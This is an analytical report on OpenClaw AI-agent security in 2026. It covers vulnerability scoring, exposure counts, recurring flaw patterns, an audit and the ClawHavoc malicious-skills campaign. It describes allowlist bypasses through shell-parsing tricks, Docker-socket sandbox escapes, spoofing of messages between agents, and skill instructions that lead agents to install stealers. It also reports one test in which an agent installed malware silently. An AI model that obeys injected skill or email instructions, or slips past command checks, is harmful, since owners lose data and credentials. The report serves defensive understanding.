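| Harm beyond the flawed component | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to availability (whether the system keeps working) | None | None | High |
| Score | 5.3 | 6.3 | 9.6 |

All three scores are based on an attacker who works over a network, starts with limited privileges, needs no help from the user and can seriously corrupt data. Under the standard formula, GitHub's 5.3 rises to 6.3 if the scorer counts harm beyond the flawed component, to 7.7 if the scorer also treats the attack as easy, and to 9.6 if the scorer adds serious harm to availability as well.

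The change log in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) shows that VulnCheck's assessment of 6 May used the same assumptions as GitHub's, and that VulnCheck replaced them on 13 May, two days before Cyera's announcement. The log does not include a reason for the change.

GitHub's score seems too low, because a write that escapes a sandbox does its harm outside the component with the flaw. In its revised score, VulnCheck treats the attack as easy, even though the attacker has to win a race, which the CVSS 4.0 specification gives as an example of a condition that makes an attack harder. Harm to availability is more debatable, because overwriting the right file could stop a machine from working, but OpenClaw's advisory mentions only the redirected write. For the March write race, GitLab assumed a difficult attack, harm beyond the component and serious harm to availability. Applying those three assumptions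 to CVE-2026-44112 would give 8.2, so a score between 6.3 and 8.2 is easier to defend than either extreme.

GitHub's 5.3 for the write race looks less reliable when compared with its score for the read race, which works in nearly the same way. GitHub scored the read race at 6.8 on CVSS 4.0, assuming an attacker already on the machine but counting harm to other systems. For the write race, it assumed a network attacker and no harm to other systems. These choices rated reading a file as more severe than overwriting one, the reverse of Cyera's order. OpenClaw's maintainers had rated the remote read race as critical in March, and its advisory carries a score of 9.4.

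Cyera scored the read race at 7.7, and VulnCheck's version 4.0 score, in OSV's *CVE-2026-44113* (2026), is 8.3. Cyera scored the heredoc flaw at 8.8 and VulnCheck at 8.7, both far above GitHub's rating of "moderate", which it gave without a number. The ownership flaw caused the least disagreement. Cyera and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) both scored it at 7.8, and VulnCheck's version 4.0 score, in OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026), is 8.5.

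### How many servers were exposed

Cyera reported that, as of May 2026, Shodan listed more than 65,000 publicly accessible OpenClaw instances and ZoomEye more than 180,000. Both are search engines that scan the internet for connected devices. A CybersecurityNews headline listed by CVEFeed put the number of exposed servers at 245,000, the sum of the two counts.

That sum is correct only if no server appears in both lists. The two companies scan the same internet, so many servers probably appear in both. If ZoomEye had found every server that Shodan found, the total would be about 180,000. Based on the two counts alone, the total could be anywhere between 180,000 and 245,000. The large difference between the counts also suggests that the services identify OpenClaw differently or keep old results for different lengths of time, so even the lower figure is uncertain.

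Neither count measures how many installations an attacker could have compromised with Claw Chain. Some of the counted servers may already have been running version 2026.4.22, and the counts do not show which ones used OpenShell or an allowlist. Computers that accept no outside connections were also at risk, since a malicious plugin or an injected email can give an attacker the foothold. The Next Web reports that OpenClaw has more than 3.2 million users. If that is roughly right, most of them are not in either count.

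### Reports of exploitation

No documented attack has used any of the four flaws. CISA listed exploitation of the write race as "none" in an assessment added to the CVE record on 7 May, eight days before Cyera's announcement drew attention to the flaw. The Hacker News article of 15 May reported no attacks. Cyera argues that each step would look like normal agent behaviour to security tools. If so, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred than it would be for ordinary malware.

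Rescana, which sells risk-management services, claims in its post *Claw Chain* that several independent sources confirmed exploitation, naming The Hacker News, Reddit and LinkedIn. The Hacker News article contains no such confirmation. The claim carries little weight because Rescana identifies no victim, date or technical trace of an attack.

CVEFeed lists five public exploits for the write race, but the entries appear to come from an automatic search for the CVE number. They include a list of OpenClaw vulnerabilities and a daily news digest with an installation guide. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-44112 Details* gives a 2.44% probability of observed exploitation within the following 30 days. The statistical model behind this figure forecasts attacks on published vulnerabilities, and it ranked this flaw above about four-fifths of the others.

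The Next Web reports that attackers had been targeting known flaws in OpenClaw versions older than 2026.1.30 since at least February, and that many installations were still running old releases in May. Anyone still using a version older than 2026.1.30 also lacked the April fixes.

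## What 470 OpenClaw advisories and an outside audit show about the causes

The link attack, the tool-call chain and Claw Chain together involve fewer than a dozen flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues drew the tool-call chain from the 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the software affected and by the stage of an attack where the flaw could be used. For selected flaws, they also used the patches to work out which mistaken assumption the developers had corrected.

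The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, while the project was still merging patches for the first group. The remaining 247 came between early March and mid-April.

| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | By 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
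| Command policy (allowlist and approvals) | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (file, browser and other tools) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Other parts | 5 | 17 | 3.6% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The paper's detailed passages still use some of the February figures, so it lists 40 Gateway advisories in one place and 121 in another.

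Command policy had the most advisories in February. By April the Gateway and the channels had both overtaken it, although its own count had also risen. These counts partly measure where researchers looked and how often the developers repeated a mistake. OpenClaw had 15 channel adapters, for example, so one error copied across them could produce 15 advisories. The Gateway's lead is more meaningful because it also had the most serious findings, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The low count for plugins and skills is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, since a malicious skill can do harm without exploiting a flaw.

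### A command list that checked the text

OpenClaw's command allowlist has to determine which program a command will start, and with which options, before the command runs. It did this by analysing the command's text. The shell then interpreted the same text by its own rules, and an attacker could exploit any difference between the two interpretations. OpenClaw patched three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February.

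One involved line breaks. When a line inside double quotes ends in a backslash, the shell removes the backslash and joins the line to the next one. OpenClaw's parser instead treated the backslash and line break as an ordinary escaped character, so an attacker could split the marker that introduces a nested command across two lines. The parser treated the result as harmless text, but the shell rejoined the marker and ran the nested command.

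Another involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many small Unix tools, including a shell. When OpenClaw recognised a program as a launcher for other programs, an "Always allow" entry named the program being launched. It did not recognise BusyBox as a launcher, so an owner who approved one shell command run through BusyBox in effect approved every later one.

The third flaw let abbreviated options get past OpenClaw's checks. OpenClaw allowed certain text tools to run without approval but blocked their dangerous options, such as one that makes `sort` start another program. Many Unix tools accept an option name with its last letters missing, as long as it matches only one option. OpenClaw checked only for the full names, so it missed the shortened ones.

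Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden patterns will not solve this, because there are too many ways to write the same command. They recommend interpreting each command as the shell would, or starting the program directly with fixed arguments, without the shell. Later fixes support their argument. In April, OpenClaw fixed the heredoc flaw in Claw Chain, in which the shell again changed a command after the check. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* in August, half a year after the first patches, list fixes for escaped line breaks, abbreviated options and commands hidden behind wrapper programs. These may be new instances of the problem rather than failures of the earlier patches.

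The August notes also show that OpenClaw now prompts a person about some shell commands it cannot analyse. This should make the allowlist more reliable, though with more interruptions, but only for owners who use approvals.

### A sandbox that accepted unsafe settings

OpenClaw's optional sandbox is normally a Docker container. Docker isolates containers by default, but whoever starts one can request exceptions, such as access to a folder on the host. Until a patch in February, OpenClaw copied these requests from its configuration into Docker's start command without checking them.

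The most dangerous exception was access to Docker's control socket, the file programs use to send commands to Docker. Code inside the container could use the socket to start a second container with full privileges and the host's file system attached. Sharing a folder that contained the socket, directly or in a subfolder, had the same effect. Other settings could connect the container directly to the host's network or turn off the Linux security filters that restrict what it can do.

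To exploit this flaw, an attacker had to influence the sandbox's configuration, perhaps through a malicious plugin, an altered settings file or an agent that could write to it. An attacker with full control of the configuration could have turned the sandbox off, as in the link attack, so the flaw mattered most where an attacker could change the container's settings but not disable the sandbox. Exploiting the flaw was also harder to notice than disabling the sandbox, because an owner who checked would still have found it running.

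The patch added 691 lines of code and removed 6. Suwansathit and colleagues infer from this ratio that OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and had no protection of its own against a configuration that overrode them. The ratio is weak evidence, since the new checking module accounts for only 208 of the added lines. The old code supports their conclusion better, because it passed on every requested folder unchanged.

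OpenClaw has since tightened these settings further. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the platform now checks each shared folder's path twice, once as written and again after following any links, and owners cannot disable the list of forbidden locations. OpenClaw's *Configuration* adds that containers have no network access unless the owner grants it, and that OpenClaw blocks them from joining the host's network.

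### Trust decided separately in each part

Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of the 470 advisories to a design in which each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for what to trust, and no single check covered a request from its origin to its effect. They argue that this design made the same mistakes recur and let attackers combine modest flaws in different parts into attacks that patching individual parts does not reliably stop.

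There is strong evidence that mistakes recurred. In 13 advisories from the February snapshot, a channel adapter recognised permitted senders by a name that someone else could take. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone could change their display name to "alice" and pass a check meant for the user whose permanent ID was alice. Telegram gives each account a permanent number, but OpenClaw also accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim. The developers had treated this as a feature and wrote an automated test to confirm that it worked. The patch renamed the test and reversed the expected result.

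Ten more advisories from that snapshot concern adapters that accepted requests without properly verifying that they came from the messaging platform. OpenClaw had documented a way to skip this check for the phone service Twilio and described doing so as "less secure".

The name problem also persisted after the first fixes. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes agentgg, a tool that turns the patterns in old advisories into automated searches. The tool found the same error in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. Discord and Matrix were among the platforms in the original 13 advisories, which suggests that the earlier patches missed some checks in those adapters.

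A shared identity check would probably have prevented most of these flaws, but any error in it would have affected every channel at once. One example of the kind of error that could have spread is the phone-call flaw Fort describes, in which the code compared only the end of the caller's number with approved numbers and accepted an empty caller ID.

There is less evidence that flaws combine. The paper works through one full chain, the tool-call chain. Patches to separate parts closed it, so the paper's claim that such attacks resist local patches is too strong for its main example. A central check would not necessarily have stopped the last step. The attacker already held an operator's token, so the check would have needed a specific rule against changing approval settings by that route, which is what the local patch added. A central check would have helped more at the first step, when an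 address chosen by the model reached code written for addresses supplied by a trusted person.

A flaw in how OpenClaw passes messages between agents fits the argument better. OpenClaw lets one agent send a message into another agent's conversation. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as the user's, and the receiving model could not distinguish them from the owner's. An attacker who had manipulated one agent, for example through a planted email, could use it to give orders to another agent with more access. OpenClaw now records where each message came from and adds a short label for the model to read. This is weaker protection than blocking the message, because it works only if the model takes the label into account.

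Some apparent combinations give an attacker nothing new. GitLab lists a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.9 that let someone with the Gateway's token or password make it read and write conversation files in other locations on the host. The link attack could supply the token, but it was an administrator's token, which already let the attacker run commands. Suwansathit and colleagues do not count how many of the 470 flaws combine usefully or compare OpenClaw with a platform that decides trust centrally. Their account of the repeated mistakes is convincing, but it remains uncertain how much the design added to the danger of combined attacks.

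### The maintainers' reply

Steinberger answered the critics in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog. Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309 reports, or about 12 a day. It published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical, or 87%, and published the other 14. It rejected 54% of the remaining reports.

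These figures do not undermine the Texas A&M study. Its count of 470 by mid-April is close to the 535 published by the end of the month, so the study probably covers reports that the maintainers had already accepted.

According to Steinberger, many of the rejected reports described intended behaviour, typically that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, or that an optional mode labelled dangerous is unsafe. He blames incentives in security research, where finding a flaw in a famous project helps a career more than fixing one does. He also points to curl, a widely used download tool, which ended its bug bounty in January after receiving too many technical-sounding reports that contained nothing exploitable.

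Another of his examples is a report that amounts to "if I already have the token I can do bad things." Such a report is usually worthless by itself. But in January a link could steal the token, and a maintainer who judges each report separately can miss how one flaw enables another. CVSS scores do not capture this either. OpenClaw did publish the forged-approval flaw, which also began with a credential, because it let a caller bypass a further control. But the maintainers were judging their own software, and the post does not break down the 95 rejections by reason, so the 87% is best read as the rate at which they disagreed with reporters who had rated their own findings critical.

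Steinberger accepts that many reports were right, and says the project fixed flaws including authentication bugs, confused privileges, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in approvals. The project also moved functions from the core into plugins to expose less code. A second person now works on releases with Steinberger. He notes that some fixes made the software less convenient for ordinary users, although most protected against threats that arise only when several people share an agent.

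His criticism of *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, is only partly fair. He objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get with the default settings. Giving the agents administrator rights was unusual, but OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default, and by April its defaults also let agents run shell commands without approval.

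### What the trust model leaves to the owner

The maintainers judge reports against OpenClaw's trust model, which treats each Gateway as a single trust boundary. They therefore close some types of report without action, and OpenClaw publishes a list of these types. The list includes reports that one user of a shared Gateway can see another's conversations.

This exclusion is broad. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same Gateway, and can message those agents. If a couple share a Gateway, someone who manipulates one partner's agent may be able to read the other's conversations. OpenClaw recommends that people who need protection from each other use separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines or under separate user accounts.

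The security model makes sense for one person with one Gateway, because there is no second user to protect. The owner still has to decide who can message the agent, which tools it has and whether it runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw advises owners to make these decisions first and to assume that someone can manipulate the language model, so that a manipulated agent has a "limited blast radius". The defaults follow only part of this advice. They restrict who can connect to the Gateway, but the owner may still ask the agent to read a stranger's email, and without a sandbox, an instruction hidden in that email could affect any file the owner can change.

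OpenClaw's descriptions of its defaults differ in tone. In an overview of its security pages, OpenClaw tells owners who keep the defaults that they are "in good shape". *The trust boundary* states more precisely that "the enterprise posture requires explicit configuration". Owners can check their setup with two commands, one that shows where the agent's commands will run and one that looks for risky settings.

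### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published a recap of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, lists 24 confirmed flaws, of which none were critical, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. In version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support version 2026.7.33, OpenClaw fixed all the flaws it considered actionable.

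The audit was part of a programme that, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, connects researchers, maintainers and incident responders to deal with serious flaws in open-source software. The auditors used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help search for flaws, then reviewed the results themselves. In the programme's first weeks, engineers at Trail of Bits had developed ways to give Codex an open-ended objective and let it work independently until it met a set condition. The audit came from outside the project, but through OpenAI, which employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw. This connection makes the result weaker as an independent endorsement, but it is no reason to doubt the flaws the audit found.

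ClawBeat reports four recurring problems:

- Permissions did not always carry through a request with several steps. A helper agent, for instance, might not inherit the limits of the person whose request had started it.
- OpenClaw used several internal names for the same thing, which led to inconsistent treatment.
- OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource or action and then used another.
- A long-running agent could keep access that its owner had since revoked, because OpenClaw did not check again while it worked.

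Several of the audit's findings resemble the earlier flaws. The Claw Chain races also left a gap between a check and the action that followed it, and the shortened command options passed because OpenClaw did not recognise two names as the same option. The auditors used different methods from Suwansathit and colleagues and reported their results about five months later, so the similarity supports the view that OpenClaw's design encouraged these errors. It also suggests that hundreds of individual patches had not removed the causes.

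The absence of critical flaws is encouraging, but it depends on what counts as a flaw. If a planted email causes an agent without a sandbox to delete its owner's photographs, OpenClaw's trust model does not count this as a vulnerability unless the email also bypasses a separate control. An audit that followed that model would not have included this case.

### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1, came out on 30 August. Rudolph (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that the release included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever merged. So much new code probably introduced new flaws as well as fixes.

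Many of the security changes address the problems that the auditors and the Texas A&M team described. According to OpenClaw's release notes, an approval is now tied to a specific session and person as well as a specific command. Scheduled jobs and helper agents keep the restrictions of the request that created them, and removing a device ends its existing access. OpenClaw now grades how reliably a sender's identifier has been authenticated on the channels, and warns owners whose lists still contain changeable names. This brings the software closer to the shared checks that Suwansathit and colleagues recommended. OpenClaw checks that an approved script has not changed, but this check does not cover the libraries the script loads, so the script can still do something unexpected.

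Owners can also limit each session to one of four levels of access: read-only, guarded, workspace or full. Only administrators can choose full access, which runs commands without approval prompts. The new levels do not apply automatically to existing sessions, so an owner who updated from a permissive setup may still have sessions running under the old rules. Owners can approve a recurring job once and later review or revoke that approval, which makes a forgotten permission easier to find.

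Setup is safer in one respect, because the installer now stops before creating a network installation that anyone could reach without authentication, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). Version 2.0 also introduced shared sessions, in which several people use the same agent. The owner decides who can read, make suggestions or take part, but OpenClaw warns that these controls are not a security boundary, so the trust model has not changed.

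OpenClaw's new protected-credentials feature can send a password or key to a supported service without showing it to the model, so a manipulated model doesn't have it in its text to reveal. However, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, reports that the credentials remain unencrypted on the disk. An infostealer like the one Hudson Rock found in February could probably still copy them.

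OpenClaw still lists "off" as the default for its main sandbox setting, and according to ClawBeat's summary, 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it disabled. Owners who turn on the main sandbox get a fairly strict container with no network access, read-only system files and an unprivileged user account.

An October test shows what the default can mean in practice. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises the test, in which Parvez Mohammed ran version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. Before the test, OpenClaw's own audit command had flagged the combination of a disabled sandbox and web access as critical.

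## ClawHavoc, the mass poisoning of the ClawHub marketplace

In late January 2026, attackers began filling ClawHub with skills whose instructions led people to install password-stealing malware. They did not exploit a flaw in OpenClaw. Koi, a security company that audited the marketplace, named the campaign ClawHavoc.

### From the first uploads to the removals

Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January in its report *ClawHavoc* (2026). The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot the same day, and Antiy CERT argues that the name changes made it harder for users to tell which sources were official.

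OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, then 386 between 31 January and 2 February. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of those 386.

Koi announced its findings on 1 February, after its researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and validated every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from what appeared to be a single campaign because their tactics were nearly identical. OpenSourceMalware also found that the skills it studied relied on the same server. That points to a common operation but does not prove that one person controlled every account, and Antiy CERT left open how the publishers were related.

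According to a 3 February notice on GitHub, maintainers had removed the malicious skills by hand. OpenSourceMalware had contacted Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators several times before getting an answer. Two days after the notice, Antiy CERT could still reach 60 malicious packages from another account. The project's public GitHub repository, which serves as a backup of the marketplace, also kept skills that the maintainers had deleted from ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* points out that anyone who copied the whole repository received those skills too.

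The attackers soon returned. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February and was back later that day under a slightly different name. The new version had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning. The following weekend, OpenSourceMalware found 40 more malicious skills from two accounts. OpenClaw had by then arranged for VirusTotal to scan skills, but these contained no malicious code, only a link to a convincing website that offered the malware. The site was offline by 9 February, but Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the server behind much of the campaign still active more than three months after the first disclosure.

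### How the skills reached users

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), each attempt to publish a malicious skill took attackers only the time needed to prepare a package. ClawHub also did not tie publishers to a verified identity, so the attackers' accounts looked no different from those of honest newcomers. In its *Technical Advisory* (2026), Bitdefender suspects that attackers also hijacked several legitimate GitHub accounts, including one from 2016 that uploaded a mixture of clean and malicious skills.

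Many of the skills had names that a user might type by mistake or search for. Koi found almost thirty imitations of ClawHub's command-line tool, some with just one letter doubled in the name. The largest group, 111 skills by Koi's count, posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others offered to summarise YouTube videos or connect the agent to Gmail and Google Calendar. One publisher's account name, aslaep123, differed by one letter from a genuine user's.

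The attackers also published in bulk. The hightower6eu account uploaded 28 copies of one "auto-updater", each with a few random characters after its name. Bitdefender saw another account add a malicious skill every few minutes, which suggests that the uploads were scripted. Having many copies made it more likely that users would find one in a search and that some would survive a partial clean-up.

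Bulk publishing also made ClawHub's new reporting button less useful. Steinberger added the button in response to the malicious skills and limited each user to 20 active reports. Hiding a skill took several reports, so hiding all 354 from hightower6eu at once would have taken more than a thousand reports from over fifty people. The maintainers deleted the account, which was much quicker.

In *From magic to malware*, a post for the password-manager company 1Password, Meller (2026) found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time was a "Twitter" skill that delivered malware. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to place their skills above legitimate ones. Koi and OpenSourceMalware do not mention this inflation, so there is less evidence for it than for the copied names and bulk uploads.

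These skills often contained 500 to 700 lines of plausible documentation, which Antiy CERT thinks a language model probably wrote. The documentation included an invented prerequisite, a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. Some of the earliest skills repeated this requirement in a large warning box in the setup, troubleshooting and summary sections. Security researchers call the general technique ClickFix, in which an attacker persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, usually to fix a problem that does not exist. It suited ClawHub because AI tools often need extra software, and their users are used to installing it.

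### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

Several accounts published skills that claimed to fetch share prices from Yahoo Finance. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one from the account jordanprater, and VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined another from hightower6eu. The two skills worked in much the same way.

According to its SKILL.md file, the jordanprater skill's finance functions would not work without a helper program, whose name made it look like part of OpenClaw. The skill actually had no finance functions. Windows users were told to download an archive from GitHub, unlock it with a password given in the text and run the program inside. Mac users were told to visit a web page, copy a command and paste it into Terminal. The command displayed a legitimate-looking address while it downloaded a program from the attacker's server.

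The password on the archive stopped automatic scanners from looking inside it. The skill package itself contained almost no code, and none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the one from hightower6eu. VirusTotal's separate AI analysis flagged it because it used a language model to read the instructions and detected that they told people to run software from an untrusted source.

In the case Suwansathit and colleagues describe, the agent read the skill and passed its instructions on to the owner, who ran the installer. The malware therefore ran on the owner's computer, and only the persuasion took place in the model's context. The abstract's statement that the skill's malware ran "entirely within the LLM context" does not match the paper's detailed account.

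The command allowlist never applied, and a sandbox would not have helped, because a command that the owner pastes into Terminal goes straight to the operating system without passing through OpenClaw. Even an owner with the strictest OpenClaw settings could have installed the malware this way.

The agent could also run the installer itself. The security company Trend Micro studied 39 related skills with the same kind of invented prerequisite and found that the outcome depended on the model. With GPT-4o, OpenClaw either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. With Claude Opus 4.5, it detected the trick and stopped. Trend Micro does not report how many times it tried each model, so the comparison does not show how often each outcome occurs.

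The allowlist does apply when the agent runs the command, if the owner has set one up. macOS also provides some protection, and in Trend Micro's analysis its security check rejected the downloaded program. If the user went ahead anyway, the malware showed a fake dialogue box asking for the Mac's password, then asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that some OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission.

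### What the malware took

Most of the companies that analysed the Mac program identified it as Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, an infostealer. According to Koi, criminals rent AMOS through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The AMOS samples ran on Intel and Apple processors. OpenSourceMalware thought a file from the first wave was probably a new strain of a different stealer.

Trend Micro found that the samples it analysed could take saved passwords and cookies from 19 browsers, as well as cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram and Discord messages, Apple Notes and the contents of the Mac's password store. They also copied documents from the Desktop, Downloads and Documents folders. They did not copy files named ".env", where developers often keep the keys to AI services, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* lists such keys among the campaign's targets, so the samples may have differed. A key saved in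 a browser or an ordinary text file would have been at risk either way.

The Trend Micro variant could not restart itself when the computer rebooted. It could still do its damage in a single run, because a stolen password remains useful until the owner changes it. According to Unit 42, however, some of the auto-updater skills set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection alive even after the user removed the skill.

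Researchers published much less about the Windows malware. Koi describes it as a trojan that could record keystrokes, and several antivirus companies also classified it as a trojan.

Six of the 341 malicious skills Koi found fell outside the main campaign. Three still listed a fake authentication tool as a prerequisite. Two were working Polymarket tools with one harmful line hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. When the agent used the search function, that code gave the attacker a live command line on the owner's computer. The last was a weather skill that sent OpenClaw's ".env" file, which held its keys to paid AI services, to an outside web address.

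### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from a few hundred to more than a thousand, mostly because companies looked at different times and counted different things.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All skills on ClawHub at the time of its audit | 341 of 2,857 (12%), 335 from one campaign |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | At least 1,184, from 12 accounts |
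| Bitdefender | Early February | Skills that its own scanner judged malicious | Almost 900, or nearly 20% |
| Koi | 16 February | Its running total as the marketplace grew | 824, against more than 10,700 skills (8%) |
| Cisco | March | Skills it attributed to ClawHavoc | Over 800, or roughly 20% |

The count of malicious skills was changing almost daily. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), published on 4 February, still gave a figure of just over 230 because it covered discoveries only up to 1 February. Koi's total more than doubled in about two weeks, but the malicious share of skills fell because the marketplace had grown almost fourfold.

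Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 is the highest in the table because it includes skills that ClawHub had already taken down. Two accounts published 90% of them. The report also counts 3,498 skills on the platform after the mass removals, but most of the 1,184 were no longer among them, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give the share of ClawHub that was malicious.

Antiy CERT attributes 677 packages to the account hightower6eu, nearly twice the 354 skills that OpenSourceMalware counted. The account may have kept uploading, since VirusTotal described its output as still growing on 2 February. Antiy CERT may also have counted several versions of one skill as separate packages.

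The 17% figure often cited in news coverage also comes from Bitdefender. Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* (2026) gives it as the malicious share of the skills Bitdefender analysed in February. Bitdefender's technical advisory puts the share at nearly 20% of all packages, and the difference may be due to scans on different days. With the advisory's count of almost 900 malicious packages, a 20% share would imply a marketplace of about 4,500 skills, which fits early February, when ClawHub was growing from Koi's first total towards its second. Both percentages include campaigns other than ClawHavoc. Bitdefender examined about 400 malicious packages closely and attributed a little over 300 to ClawHavoc and the rest to other campaigns.

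Cisco's figure is the least reliable of the five. Its count is close to Koi's 824 and its percentage is close to the one in Bitdefender's advisory, but Koi's 824 skills made up only about 8% of the marketplace by mid-February. Cisco gives no source and attributes the whole total to ClawHavoc. It probably repeated a percentage from early February that was out of date because ClawHub had since grown.

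The companies also define the campaign differently. Koi excluded a skill called bybit-agent from its count of 335 because the skill used a different fake tool, while Bitdefender cites the same skill as an example of ClawHavoc. Antiy CERT applies the name to everything it found. The number of "ClawHavoc skills" therefore depends on whose definition is used. Trend Micro's figure of more than 2,200 malicious skills is a separate measure because it covers GitHub rather than the marketplace.

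### Downloads and victims

Uploads are the best-documented part of the campaign. The evidence on downloads is patchier:

- OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu, an average of about 20 for each of the account's 354 skills.
- Snyk recorded 7,743 for the fake ClawHub tool, which came from a different account.
- The 60 packages that Antiy CERT found still online, from a third account, had 14,285 between them.

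These add up to about 29,000 downloads, but the number of people who downloaded a malicious skill could be far lower. One person might have installed several, and security companies were downloading skills to study them. With an average of only 20 downloads per skill, a few automated scanners could account for a noticeable share of the hightower6eu total. If the attackers did inflate their counts, the figures are even less reliable.

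For most of these skills, the agent or the owner also had to run the installer after the download before the computer was infected. Some people will have stopped at that point, and antivirus software may have blocked the program for others.

None of the companies that investigated the skills published a count of infected computers or described a particular victim, although Antiy CERT's timeline mentions infections among Windows and Mac users by 30 January. Given the many downloads and the well-practised deception, some users probably lost passwords or money. The scale of those losses is unknown and can't be estimated from the number of skills uploaded.

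### What the agent's authority added

ClawHavoc was mostly ordinary malware distribution in a new place. Criminals had already spread AMOS through pirated Mac software and ClickFix instructions. Look-alike names are a familiar problem on npm and PyPI. The main campaign's installer did not need an agent, because an owner who followed the instructions on the ClawHub page would have gotten the same infection. The stealer then searched the places where any computer keeps its passwords.

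Meller argues that owners are less likely to hesitate when an agent presents a malicious prerequisite as the standard installation step. This is plausible, since they hear about the requirement from an assistant they already trust instead of from a stranger's web page. But nobody measured whether people were more likely to run the installer when an agent recommended it. An agent can also recognise the trick, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, and warn the owner.

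Attackers may also not need to deceive a person if the agent can run commands itself. The best evidence is Trend Micro's result with GPT-4o, although it comes from the company's own analysis, not from a victim's computer. It is unknown how many real infections happened without the owner running anything.

Three of the six skills that Koi set apart from the main campaign depended most on the agent. The weather skill stole keys that were on the computer only because the owner ran an agent. The two Polymarket tools worked without the owner installing anything else or pasting a command. In Bitdefender's example, a user asked which Polymarket markets were most popular. To answer, the agent ran the skill's script, which connected the computer to the attacker. An allowlist would have offered little protection if the owner had already approved that script, because OpenClaw checks the command that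 starts a script but not the commands inside it.

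## Malicious skills that passed the marketplace's checks

When the ClawHavoc uploads began in January 2026, ClawHub relied on a word filter and user reports. By late November, it put every new release through several scanners and a language model review before anyone could install it. Some malicious skills passed the weaker checks in place between February and May. In June, a security company showed that a skill could also become harmful after a review even if nobody changed it.

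### How ClawHub screens a skill

The first check ClawHub added was VirusTotal scanning, which Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packed each new skill into an archive and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal had already analysed an archive with that hash, ClawHub used the existing result. Otherwise it uploaded the archive to VirusTotal. Antivirus engines searched it for known malware, and Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature built on Google's Gemini model, read SKILL.md and the files it referred to and summarised what they would do.

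ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, put warnings on suspicious ones but left them available, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw also promised to rescan every active skill daily. It warned that the arrangement was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature.

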